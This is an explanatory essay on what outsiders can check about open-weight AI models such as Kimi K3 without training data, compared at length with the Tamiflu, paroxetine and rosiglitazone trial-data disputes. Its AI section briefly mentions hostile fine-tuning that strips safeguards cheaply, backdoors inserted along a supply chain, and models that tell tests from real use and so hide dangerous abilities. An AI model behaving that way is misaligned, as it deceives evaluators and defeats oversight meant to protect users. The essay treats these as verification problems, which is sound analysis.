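# What outsiders can verify about the safety of open-weight AI models without the training data

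## Open-weight models, safety claims and the drug-trial comparison

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, also called weights, are billions or trillions of numbers that an algorithm adjusts during training until the model predicts its training material well. They contain most of what the model has learned. OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on private servers and sell access. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights but seldom the training data, which consists of the text, examples of good answers, and practice tasks with rewards that the model learned from.

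Developers who release a model's weights but not its training data also make safety claims, which are statements about the model's abilities, behaviour or training history that bear on harm. Regulators and researchers want to check these claims, and the missing data seems an obvious obstacle. Pharmaceutical companies similarly spent decades publishing short accounts of their drug trials while keeping the detailed records private. Outside reviewers who later obtained the records sometimes reached different conclusions about the drugs. How well the comparison applies to AI depends on which claims outsiders can test with the weights alone and what the training data would add.

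### What a release contains

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a large open-weight model. Moonshot announced it in mid-July 2026 and released the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 27 July. The blogger Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the architecture and a long table of test scores. Moonshot also published a technical report and, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), parts of the software it uses to train and run models. Diogenes / Oratis, in the study notes *Kimi K3*, put the technical report at 47 pages and counted six engineering repositories under standard open-source licences.

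The weights are under Moonshot's own, stricter licence, which still permits use, redistribution and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset). iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* lists the extra conditions, which apply to large hosting businesses and to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, so they would rarely affect a researcher.

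Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot kept the datasets and published only its method of collecting them, so nobody could reproduce the model from scratch. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, observe that most frontier models called "open source" are open-weight only, because the release leaves out the training pipeline and the datasets. Fully open models, with public weights, data, code and training recipes, are rarer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, grant that developers may have legitimate reasons for withholding components, such as privacy or competitive advantage, and ask them to specify more precisely which ones they share. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, said more bluntly in Scientific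 American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that "we might not know what's in there."

The training data consists of several bodies of material, because developers build a model in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, removing duplicates and sometimes harmful content. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, producing a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model with worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

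According to Neurohive, earlier Kimi models generated many of K3's worked examples. Moonshot then used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist versions and merged them into one. Training and evaluation together used about 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines where the model attempts tasks. A complete disclosure of K3's training data would have to include those tasks and their scoring rules as well as the text.

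### What a holder of the weights can do

Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model, inspect it and change it.

Anyone running an open-weight model can choose the inputs and record the outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call this black-box access because it needs no view of the internals, and they treat it as the minimum for a meaningful audit. Paying customers of a closed model have it too, but testers who hold the weights are also independent of the developer, who cannot swap the model halfway through a test, turn a particular tester away or see the tester's questions.

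Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model's weights and the internal activity they produce. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and weight access to crash-testing it and then examining every component. This slightly overstates what weight access reveals, because an engineer knows what a brake pad is for, whereas Bengio and colleagues describe the inner workings of current models as poorly understood.

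Open-weight models differ most from closed ones in how freely users can modify them. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list several ways to do this, including fine-tuning, pruning (deleting parts of the network) and merging with other models. Users can switch off any filter that the developer ships around the model, and enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards inside it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues interpret outside tests as showing that post-training defences designed to resist such tampering last for at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defence that held for thousands of steps. Testers can also make the changes an attacker would make and measure the result.

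A model's size limits who can test it independently. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that AI systems use. Well-funded laboratories and government institutes can do that, but many academics would have to rent the model from a hosting company and would lose some independence.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for information beyond the weights: methodology, code, documentation, data, deployment details and the findings of the developer's internal evaluations. K3's technical report supplies some of this, in the form that Moonshot chose. Training data and internal test findings are both on that list, but the difference between them matters a good deal for the drug-trial comparison.

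### Five kinds of safety claim

Developers' safety claims fall into five kinds.

1. What the model can do. Example: a developer states that its model cannot give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon.
2. How the model behaves as shipped. Example: Moonshot's launch post warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous.
3. How the model behaves after modification. Example: a developer states that the model stays below a danger threshold even after an attacker has fine-tuned it on harmful material.
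4. Whether the model hides anything. Example: a developer states that the model has no backdoor, meaning planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.
5. What went into the training and what stayed out. Example: a developer states that it removed texts on dangerous virology before pre-training.

Testers can directly check claims about what an open-weight model can do and how it behaves as released, because they have the model itself. Claims that a model *cannot* do something are harder to settle than claims that it can. One success proves that the model has an ability, while a failure may only mean that the tester tried too little. Trying to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and Casper and colleagues cite work in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised performance well above the advertised level.

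A claim about how a model behaves after it is modified covers an open-ended set of possible changes. Casper and colleagues think testing them all would take too much computation, and they found no agreed standard for which attacks to try. When they wrote, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported running hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

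Hidden behaviour is even harder to detect, because a well-made backdoor is designed to pass ordinary tests. Open-weight models often pass through many hands, and Casper and colleagues point out that any single participant in a long supply chain has an opportunity to insert a backdoor. Dangerous behaviour could also stay hidden without anyone planting it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed.

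A model's weights are an incomplete record of how it was trained. The Decoder, for instance, took K3's weaker results in cybersecurity and mathematics as a possible sign of distillation (training on the outputs of a more capable model), but other training histories could have produced the same scores.

The most important training-history claim is that the developer filtered the data, meaning it removed chosen material before training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes careful curation and filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. A developer who announces filtering usually claims that it removed the material, that the model lacks the knowledge as a result, and that fine-tuning cannot easily restore that knowledge. Testers can probe the last two claims on the weights, but the first is about training history.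 Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, and another, on gpt-oss, in which it proved ineffective. They add that precise comparison is difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered.

### Four levels of information about a drug trial

Outsiders can learn about a drug trial at four levels of detail. For example, a participant might leave a trial of a heart drug in the sixth week, after fainting at work.

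The journal article runs to a few pages, and its authors decide which outcomes to feature and how much space to give to harms. The participant probably appears there as a fraction of a percentage point in the share who withdrew. A trial registry is a public database where sponsors list their trials and post summary results. Its forms have fixed entries, including counts of adverse events, so the fainting may add one to a row in a table, but the posted results are still totals and averages.

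The clinical study report is the sponsor's full account of the trial for regulators, often thousands of pages long. It contains the trial's plan, statistical methods, extensive tables and written narratives of serious events. A reviewer might read there that the participant had fainted twice before, and that the trial doctor judged the event unrelated to the drug. Individual participant data are each person's records, including doses, dates and measurements, in a form that a statistician can reanalyse. With these data, a reviewer who disagrees with the trial doctor can reclassify the fainting and every similar case, and see whether the drug still looks safe.

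Each level removes some of the sponsor's discretion in describing what happened. None can reveal an effect that nobody measured, but all four record the effects observed in people who took the drug or a comparison treatment.

### Why training data are not patient records

Unlike drug-trial data, training data are an ingredient of the product rather than a record of its effects. A virology paper in a pre-training dataset, for example, was written before the model existed, so it can't be an observation of the model's behavior. The closest pharmaceutical equivalent is the factory's list of raw materials.

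An auditor who has only the training data often cannot establish how a model behaves. Cen and Alur point out that the same data can yield many different models, depending on the architecture, the learning algorithm and its settings, and that these models may differ substantially in accuracy, fairness and robustness. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained architecture and the trained model, and conclude that only access to the trained model, which an open-weight release provides, avoids this problem.

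The developer's own test records are the closer counterpart of patient records. For every task, they include the prompt, the model's full output, the score and the reason for the score. Developers rarely publish these in full. K3's model card is more like a journal article or registry entry, with one or two figures per benchmark and footnotes on how Moonshot ran the tests. According to one footnote, a rival model, Claude Fable 5, triggered a fallback on 13 of 80 tasks in an in-house coding test and refused another. Readers can see that this may distort the comparison, but they would need the results for each task to recompute it.

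Outsiders who doubt a claim about an open-weight model can also run a new test, including one that the developer never thought of or preferred not to run. Drug reviewers lack this advantage, because a new trial needs patients, ethical approval, a great deal of money and often years. Tse and colleagues say that outside researchers can use such tests to find discrepancies between developers' claims and a model's actual behaviour.

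Outsiders cannot replace all of a developer's records by running new tests. A developer may keep the questions in its in-house benchmark private. Some safety evidence also comes from uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model than without it, and these are expensive for outsiders to repeat. The records from uplift studies are individual participant data in the ordinary sense, so the comparison with drug trials applies to them almost without adjustment.

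Training data can also change what a test result means. Bengio and colleagues list contamination among the weaknesses of current evaluations, because a model that trained on a test's questions may be answering from memory. New questions avoid this problem, but only for the abilities they cover. Some disputes are about the developer's conduct. Cen and Alur note that the trained model does not reveal the developer's process and reasoning, while much of US law considers intent in deciding who is culpable. A regulator who asks whether a company took reasonable care will need the company's documents, however the model performs in tests.

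## Tamiflu and the unpublished trial reports

Oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, is an influenza drug that blocks neuraminidase, an enzyme that helps newly made viruses leave an infected cell. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1999, and governments later bought it in bulk because they feared a pandemic. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) reports that the US stockpile was worth nearly $1.5 billion before the H1N1 pandemic of 2009. The US health department expected the drug to reduce hospital admissions and save lives, and regulators in Europe and Australia expected it to reduce complications of influenza.

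Doshi and colleagues traced most of these claims, and perhaps all of them, to one article. In 2003 Kaiser and colleagues pooled ten trials that Roche had run in the late 1990s and reported that oseltamivir reduced both hospital admissions and lower respiratory tract complications, such as bronchitis and pneumonia. The FDA knew of the same ten trials and had reached the opposite conclusion. It made Roche state on the American label that nobody had shown the drug to prevent such complications.

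### A paediatrician's question

A systematic review from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, had repeated Kaiser's finding. In July 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, wrote to Cochrane to question the review. According to *Complications* (Cohen 2009), Hayashi had noticed that the reviewers took the conclusion from Kaiser without analysing the trials themselves. Only two of the ten trials had appeared in full in peer-reviewed journals. For the others, Kaiser's article mostly cited conference proceedings and abstracts. Four of its authors were Roche employees and another was a paid consultant to the company.

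The reviewers could not answer Hayashi from the public evidence. One of them, Doshi, called that evidence "fragmented and inconsistent" in *Neuraminidase inhibitors* (2009). The reviewers asked Roche for the data. In October 2009 Roche declined because another group was starting a similar analysis. It also offered a confidentiality agreement that would have required the reviewers to keep both the data and the agreement itself secret. They refused to sign. Their updated review left out Kaiser's unpublished trials. As they recalled in *Ensuring safe and effective drugs* (2011), it concluded that the drug's effect on complications was unknown.

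The BMJ, the medical journal that published the update, supported the reviewers. On 8 December 2009 Roche promised in the journal to release full study reports for the ten trials "within the coming days". It sent about 3,200 pages of extracts, and the reviewers did not immediately realise that these were incomplete. Doshi and colleagues describe the reasons Roche gave over the next year and a half for withholding the rest. It cited patient confidentiality, questioned the reviewers' independence and complained that they had copied journalists into emails. Roche also asked to see their analysis plan first, a request they thought reasonable. They sent the plan in December 2010 but still did not receive the full reports. In April 2011 Roche told them they already had all the detail they needed.

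The European Medicines Agency (EMA) was more forthcoming, and in 2011 it answered a freedom of information request with tens of thousands of pages. Roche eventually released 77 full reports, long after the reviewers had asked for 36. GlaxoSmithKline also released full reports on zanamivir (Relenza), an inhaled drug of the same class. The reviewers could now share the reports with anyone. By their count, they assessed more than 160,000 pages of regulatory documents. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues published the resulting review in 2014 as *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*.

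### What the reports contained

One Tamiflu trial took up seven pages in a journal and 8,545 pages in its clinical study report. Jefferson and colleagues calculated that 60% of the patient data from Roche's late-stage, placebo-controlled treatment trials had never been published. This included data from the largest treatment trial, M76001, which had more than 1,400 participants.

The reports also included blank copies of the forms on which doctors recorded pneumonia. A typical form had a yes-or-no box for whether the patient had "reported any sinusitis, otitis, bronchitis, other chest infection or pneumonia". No trial defined pneumonia. Some forms had space for X-ray results, but the reports did not include those results. A reader of Kaiser's article would have seen a count of complications without knowing how loosely the doctors had diagnosed them. A comparable gap in AI would be a benchmark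 score published without the rule for marking an answer correct.

The trial staff could also record an illness such as pneumonia as a complication of influenza, an adverse event of the treatment, or both, depending on the trial and the circumstances. The reviewers never fully understood the rule for choosing, even with the full reports. They coined the word "compliharms" for these events and tried to count them whatever their label. In one trial the staff did not record a returning set of flu-like symptoms as an adverse event, which would tend to hide any headaches or stomach upsets that the drug caused.

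Doshi and colleagues found serious adverse events in trials whose journal articles had not reported any. The reviewers found other errors only when they compared summary tables with the listings for individual participants. In one prevention trial, a patient taking oseltamivir went into hospital with severe confusion. The patient stopped the drug and recovered, but the confusion came back when the patient resumed it. This recurrence is much stronger evidence of a side effect than a single episode. The clinical study report had misclassified the first episode as "mental impairment", and the journal that published the trial later printed a correction.

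Some of the findings cast doubt on the trials themselves. In 11 of the 20 oseltamivir trials, the placebo capsules had a different cap from the oseltamivir capsules, so some participants may have guessed which they were taking. The placebo contained dehydrocholic acid, which can upset the stomach and could make the drug seem easier on the stomach than it was. Only one of the reports included a protocol (the plan that sets a trial's outcomes and methods) dated before the first patient enrolled. Without an early protocol, a reviewer cannot tell whether the company chose an outcome before or after seeing the results.

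These discoveries persuaded the reviewers to stop using journal articles as data. They included a trial in the formal analysis only if its clinical study report was complete and consistent, both with itself and with other documents about the trial. They also read the regulators' comments. Cochrane reviewers usually record an "unclear" risk of bias when an article omits a detail, because a longer document may supply it. When the full report omitted the detail as well, Jefferson and colleagues recorded a high risk. This rule is severe, because a missing description does not prove that the company did anything wrong.

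Evidence from other drugs also suggests that clinical study reports are more complete than journal articles. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a German comparison of documents from 16 drug assessments. Clinical study reports gave complete information on 90% of the 12 methods and outcomes items checked, compared with 51% for registry reports and 46% for journal articles. The extra detail takes a lot of work to use. One researcher needed 28 full-time days to read and annotate the FDA's files on oseltamivir alone.

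### What the reviewers concluded

Jefferson and colleagues obtained 107 clinical study reports and included 46 trials in their formal analysis. Twenty of these, with 9,623 participants, tested oseltamivir. The manufacturers had sponsored every trial. The reviewers used an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps the two groups comparable by including everyone randomly assigned to the drug or the placebo, whether or not tests later confirmed influenza.

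In adults, oseltamivir shortened the time to first relief of symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It shortened that time by 29 hours in the single trial of healthy children, but had no measurable effect in children with asthma. The reviewers found no significant effect on hospital admissions. The risk ratio (the risk on the drug divided by the risk on placebo) was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 1.50, so the trials were compatible with either a substantial decrease or a substantial increase in admissions.

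Doctors reported about one fewer case of pneumonia for every 100 adults who took oseltamivir, but the effect was not significant in the trials with more detailed diagnostic forms. Across 32 studies of both drugs, treatment seemed to halve pneumonia where the diagnostic criteria were unclear (risk ratio 0.51) and made no difference where the forms required objective evidence (1.01). Trials with better forms may have differed in other ways, and pneumonia was rare in all the trials, but the pattern is a good reason to distrust the reported reduction of one case per 100.

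Harms were easier to establish. One extra adult vomited for every 22 who took the drug as treatment, and one felt nauseous for every 28. When healthy people took it to prevent influenza, it averted one symptomatic case for every 33 people and caused one extra psychiatric event for every 94, although the confidence interval for the psychiatric figure ran from 36 to 1,538. The reviewers concluded that the evidence did not support stockpiling. In a statement quoted in Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*, Roche rejected the conclusions and called the methods "often unclear and inappropriate".

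### The patient-level analysis

A year later, the Lancet published *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015), an analysis of individual participant data from nine Roche trials with 4,328 patients. Roche supplied the data and indirectly paid for the work. According to the acknowledgements, which CEBM (2015) reproduces, Roche gave an unrestricted grant to a foundation called the Multiparty Group for Advice on Science, and neither Roche nor the foundation had any role in the analysis or the decision to publish.

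Dobson and colleagues analysed all the patients, as Cochrane had done, and also the subgroup with laboratory evidence of influenza.

| Effect of oseltamivir in adults with flu symptoms | Jefferson and colleagues, all patients | Dobson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time to relief of symptoms | 16.8 hours shorter | 17.8 hours shorter in all patients, 25.2 in infected patients |
| Chest complications | Unverified pneumonia down 1.0 percentage point | Complications needing antibiotics down 3.8 points in infected patients |
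| Hospital admissions | No significant effect (risk ratio 0.92) | Down 1.1 points in infected patients (risk ratio 0.37) |
| Nausea | Up 3.7 points | Up 3.7 points |
| Vomiting | Up 4.6 points | Up 4.7 points |

The two teams almost agreed on flu symptoms and on the side effects of nausea and vomiting. They differed on complications and hospital admissions, which were the main reasons for stockpiling. Dobson and colleagues said in LSHTM's *Study suggests Tamiflu reduces length of symptoms, complications, and hospital admissions* that the benefits needed to be weighed carefully against the nausea and vomiting.

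### Why fuller data did not settle the argument

Much of the dispute is about which patients to count. Frederick Hayden, a virologist who co-wrote Kaiser's article and had earlier received fees and research grants from Roche, criticized the Cochrane review in a 2012 comment on a previous version. He argued that an influenza drug should not be expected to help people who have some other infection, so including them understates the benefit. He added that severe outcomes are too rare in healthy outpatients for these trials to detect, so "no evidence" of an effect was an overstatement. The reviewers supported that point in their reply, where they calculated that a trial would need about 800,000 participants to detect a difference in hospital admissions as small as the one they had observed.

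The reviewers had a serious objection to counting only infected patients. The trials classified patients as infected if a laboratory grew the virus from a sample or if their antibodies rose fourfold. The antibody rise appears only after treatment has begun, and Jefferson and colleagues found it less often in patients who took oseltamivir (risk ratio 0.92), so about one in twenty of the expected cases was missing from the infected group on the drug. The two infected groups were therefore no longer randomized, and the patients left out may have been the sicker ones. So few patients were hospitalized that a handful in the wrong group could change the result.

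Adding uninfected patients should weaken a real effect without removing it. In Dobson's data, adding them reduced the symptom benefit from 25.2 hours to 17.8. Dobson also found a benefit for hospital admissions among infected patients, but it almost disappeared in Cochrane's full population, a larger drop than dilution readily explains. But the two teams used somewhat different sets of trials, and there were so few admissions that the gap could be chance.

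Hayden suggested avoiding the problem by comparing only patients whose virus cultures were already positive when they enrolled, because the drug could not have influenced that test. The reviewers agreed in principle that such a group would be valid, but said they lacked the data for many of the analyses Hayden proposed.

Patient-level data did help test whether these drugs act specifically on influenza. Jefferson and colleagues suspected that the drugs instead relieve symptoms in general. They found that zanamivir shortened symptoms about equally in infected and uninfected patients, but they could not make the same comparison for oseltamivir because the clinical study reports omitted the necessary figures. Dobson and colleagues could, and according to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, they found a benefit in infected patients and none in the others. This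 counts against Jefferson and colleagues' suspicion, though it relies on the same disputed classification.

The choice of outcome mattered as much as the choice of patients. Jefferson and colleagues describe two earlier reanalyses of the same eleven trials, both of which included everyone randomly assigned. Roche had approached two Harvard academics, Hernán and Lipsitch, and given them patient-level data. They found a significant reduction in lower respiratory complications, though a smaller one than Kaiser's. Ebell and colleagues used the main sections of the clinical study reports and found no evidence of an effect on pneumonia, on hospital admissions, or on pneumonia combined with ear and sinus infections. Bronchitis, which is common and usually mild, counts as a lower respiratory complication but was not among Ebell's outcomes.

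Researchers also disagreed about individual events. In one large prevention trial, the reviewers counted every headache during treatment and found them in 39% of people on placebo, 43% on the standard dose and 47% on a double dose. They took this rise as evidence that the drug causes headaches. The journal article, on which Hayden was lead author, had called the proportions similar. Hayden returned to the sponsor's tables and excluded the headaches that the trial staff had judged unrelated to the drug. The figures fell to 22%, 24% and 25%, and Hayden did not consider the difference clinically relevant. Anyone reading the detailed records still has to decide whether the trial staff judged those headaches correctly.

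Roche's funding does not seem to explain the whole disagreement, because Hernán and Lipsitch received no funding for their analysis and still found fewer chest complications among all patients. Oseltamivir probably reduces the number of people diagnosed with a chest complication. It is unclear how many of those complications were serious, because nobody can X-ray the patients now.

The effect on hospital admissions is even less certain. More recent evidence concerns people already in hospital, so it cannot show whether the drug prevents admissions. Bai, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Oseltamivir Treatment vs Supportive Care for Seasonal Influenza Requiring Hospitalization*, compared 11,073 adults and found that those who received oseltamivir early had a 1.8% lower risk of dying in hospital, after adjustment. Doctors had chosen who got the drug, so the groups may have differed in ways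 that the researchers could not correct for, and the researchers called for clinical trials.

### What the regulators knew

The FDA had been cautious from the start. Its reviewers used the word "modest" six times in a 50-page assessment from 1999. In April 2000 the agency objected to Roche's advertising claim that Tamiflu cut secondary complications by 45%, which lacked substantial evidence. The FDA never approved the drug for stopping transmission between people, a use central to the World Health Organization's plan for containing a pandemic. Its reviewers noticed that trial staff handed out the second of two symptom diaries inconsistently, so nobody could properly track whether symptoms returned. Jefferson and colleagues learned of that flaw from the FDA's files, because the clinical study reports did not mention it.

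The EMA, by contrast, accepted the claim that Tamiflu reduced complications. Its product information described this reduction in an analysis of 2,413 infected patients, the same number as in Kaiser's article. For years, official documents in Europe and the United States contradicted each other. A doctor with only the journal articles could not have worked out which regulator was right, because the articles did not show how many trials existed, how trial staff had diagnosed pneumonia or whether the infected groups were comparable.

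Even the regulators had not examined everything. The FDA and the EMA both largely ignored M76001, the biggest treatment trial. The FDA had rerun Roche's analyses for the main trials, but the reviewers found no sign that the EMA had done so. Roche said it had made full data available to health authorities around the world. When Doshi and colleagues asked the EMA, they learned that it lacked the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never requested them. The EMA later adopted a policy of publishing such reports.

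## Paroxetine and rosiglitazone: summaries against patient records

The Tamiflu reviewers worked mainly from clinical study reports and saw few records of individual patients. Researchers have since obtained patient records for two GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) drugs, the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) and the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia), and could compare the records with GSK's summaries. A lawsuit over paroxetine also made GSK post the trial results in which other researchers later found a possible heart risk from rosiglitazone.

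### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, began Study 329 in 1994. Doctors at 12 centres in the United States and Canada randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. Martin Keller, a psychiatrist at Brown University, and colleagues published the results in 2001 in the Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry. According to Psychiatric News (2015), they reported significantly greater improvement on paroxetine than on placebo. They concluded that the drug was safe and effective for adolescents.

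The FDA criticised the study in 2002. The BMJ (2015) notes that American doctors still wrote over two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents that year. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports that the state alleged GSK had suppressed and misreported trial data to make Paxil look safe and effective in depressed children. The settlement required GSK to post summary results of its trials online. Sugarman, Loree and colleagues could therefore analyse all of the company's paroxetine trials, including unpublished ones, in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (2014).

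Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, founded the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials initiative. Its members ask sponsors to publish or correct neglected trials, and if a sponsor declines, independent researchers may do so instead. In 2013 they asked GSK about Study 329. GSK replied that the article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors and was not misleading. An outside team then reanalysed the trial, and *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reported that paroxetine had been neither effective nor safe in it.

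### Checking the benefits against the protocol

The team could reassess whether paroxetine worked using only the clinical study report, which GSK had put on its website. The trial's protocol named two main outcomes. One was the change in a patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52. The other was the share of patients whose score halved or fell to 8 or below.

Average scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. The protocol treated a difference of 4 points as clinically meaningful, and differences this large would arise by chance about one time in five if the treatments were equally effective. On the other main outcome, 67% of patients responded to paroxetine and 55% to placebo, a difference that could also be due to chance. None of the secondary outcomes in the protocol showed a significant benefit.

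These figures matched those in the company's report. The favourable conclusion rested on four other outcomes, the only ones that the report and the article described as significant. None was in the protocol or its amendments. According to the company's report, they came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which treatment. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of that plan but did not get it.

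The company had also skipped a step in its statistical analysis. Its protocol required an overall test of all three groups, with pairwise comparisons only if that test was significant, but the report and the article gave only the pairwise comparisons. The team acknowledged that statisticians disagree about whether the overall test is necessary, so the unplanned outcomes are the more serious problem. A reader would have needed the protocol to notice either change.

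### How the company counted suicidal events

A doctor first described each side effect on the patient's case report form. Company staff copied the doctor's words into an appendix of the clinical study report and gave each side effect a standard term from a coding dictionary. They then counted the terms, and Keller and colleagues published some of the counts in a journal.

SmithKline Beecham coded adverse events with its own dictionary, in which suicidal thoughts and acts usually became "emotional lability" and aggression became "hostility". In a case from another paroxetine trial, recorded in GSK's *Appendix VII*, the doctor wrote "suicidal gesture" and the coded term was "emotional lability". Someone who saw only a table of coded terms would probably have thought the patient was moody.

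Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' descriptions in the appendix with MedDRA, the dictionary that the FDA and GSK now use. A research assistant copied out the descriptions without the drug names, so the coders did not know which treatment each patient had received. The team also counted events that occurred while patients were tapering off treatment, which the company had assigned to a later phase of the trial. During the taper, the 19 patients coming off paroxetine had 15 psychiatric events in total, and the nine coming off placebo had one.

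| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller's article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Le Noury and colleagues | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The new figures involve some judgement. The team classed one imipramine case and one placebo case as only "possible", and said that other researchers might code three of the cases or treat the tapering period differently. It ran no significance tests on harms because it knew of no valid way to interpret them. Even the article's own count was higher on paroxetine than on placebo, but the vague label made the difference easy to miss.

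The article's other summaries also made paroxetine look safer. Keller and colleagues listed only side effects that occurred in more than 5% of patients. A common problem could fall below that threshold if coders divided it among several terms, such as by recording agitation as anxiety in one patient and nervousness in another. The article also grouped psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system". This category had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, of which 54 and 50 were headaches or dizziness. Without these, there were 61 events on paroxetine and 15 on placebo.

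### What the case report forms added

The team found gaps in the appendix, such as events that appeared in the report's patient narratives but not in the listings, so it asked GSK for the original case report forms. After long negotiations, GSK provided all 275 forms, about 77,000 pages, through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. Reading a third of the forms took about a thousand hours. At least 1,000 pages were missing from those forms, with no obvious pattern.

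The researchers chose the forms of 85 patients who had withdrawn from the trial and eight others they already knew had become suicidal. For the paroxetine patients in this group, the forms recorded 159 adverse events and the appendix only 136. Twelve of the 23 missing events were psychiatric. But the appendix also omitted 10 of the 77 events recorded for placebo patients, a similar proportion, so careless copying could explain the gap. Because the 93 patients were not a random sample, the error rate may have been different in the unchecked forms.

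After reading the forms, Le Noury and colleagues also changed the recorded reasons for leaving the trial. The company's report attributed no withdrawals during the eight weeks of treatment and the tapering period to suicidality. The team gave it as the reason for five patients on paroxetine, two on imipramine and one on placebo. The company had labelled six of the paroxetine withdrawals "intercurrent illness", which the team replaced with more specific reasons.

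The team, however, found all 11 paroxetine cases in the clinical study report, which included the doctors' descriptions of each patient, so the higher count of suicidal patients did not depend on the forms. Outsiders with the report's appendices as well as its summary tables could have recounted the cases without the thousand hours of reading.

Patient records also contain doctors' opinions about what caused an adverse event. Eleven patients on paroxetine and two on placebo had serious adverse events, but the treating doctors attributed only one of the paroxetine cases to the drug. In another case, a doctor who knew the patient was taking placebo called a suicidal event "definitely related to treatment", reasoning that the treatment had not worked. Le Noury and colleagues disregarded such judgements, as the Tamiflu reviewers had when they counted every headache.

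Some of the team had worked for GSK's opponents. One had been an expert witness for plaintiffs in paroxetine cases, and a law firm had paid another to analyse documents about Study 329. The team published its coding worksheets so that others could check its decisions. This is a good safeguard for the parts based on the public report, but anyone who wants to check the forms needs GSK's permission.

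Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* predicted that the reanalysis would have little effect on prescribing, because the FDA had first warned about paroxetine in depressed children more than a decade earlier. GSK had also already agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges that included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents.

The journal did not act until 30 September 2025, when it attached an expression of concern to the article, a notice that warns readers while a review continues. A lawyer had sued the journal's owner and publisher three weeks earlier, as Retraction Watch reported in *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Doshi called the notice "devoid of detail" because it did not say what the concerns were. A judge dismissed the lawsuit on 24 March 2026, according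 to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The journal had still not announced the outcome of its review or retracted the article.

### An alarm from summary results

The FDA approved rosiglitazone in 1999. Annual sales peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006 (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, 2020). In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic combined summary results from 42 trials with 27,847 patients. Many of the trials were unpublished, and their results came from registries, including the one GSK ran under the New York settlement.

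Posted trial summaries can be more informative about harms than journal articles. Le Noury and colleagues cite a comparison of 142 studies of six psychiatric drugs, which found that the articles left out 94 of the 151 deaths and 8 of the 15 suicides reported in the summaries. For rosiglitazone, the registries included whole trials that a journal search would have missed.

Nissen and Wolski calculated an odds ratio of 1.43 for heart attacks, meaning that the odds of a heart attack on rosiglitazone were 1.43 times the odds on the comparison treatments. For rare events, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.03 to 1.98, which narrowly excludes 1, the value for no effect. The odds ratio for death from cardiovascular causes was higher, at 1.64, but its interval of 0.98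 to 2.74 included 1.

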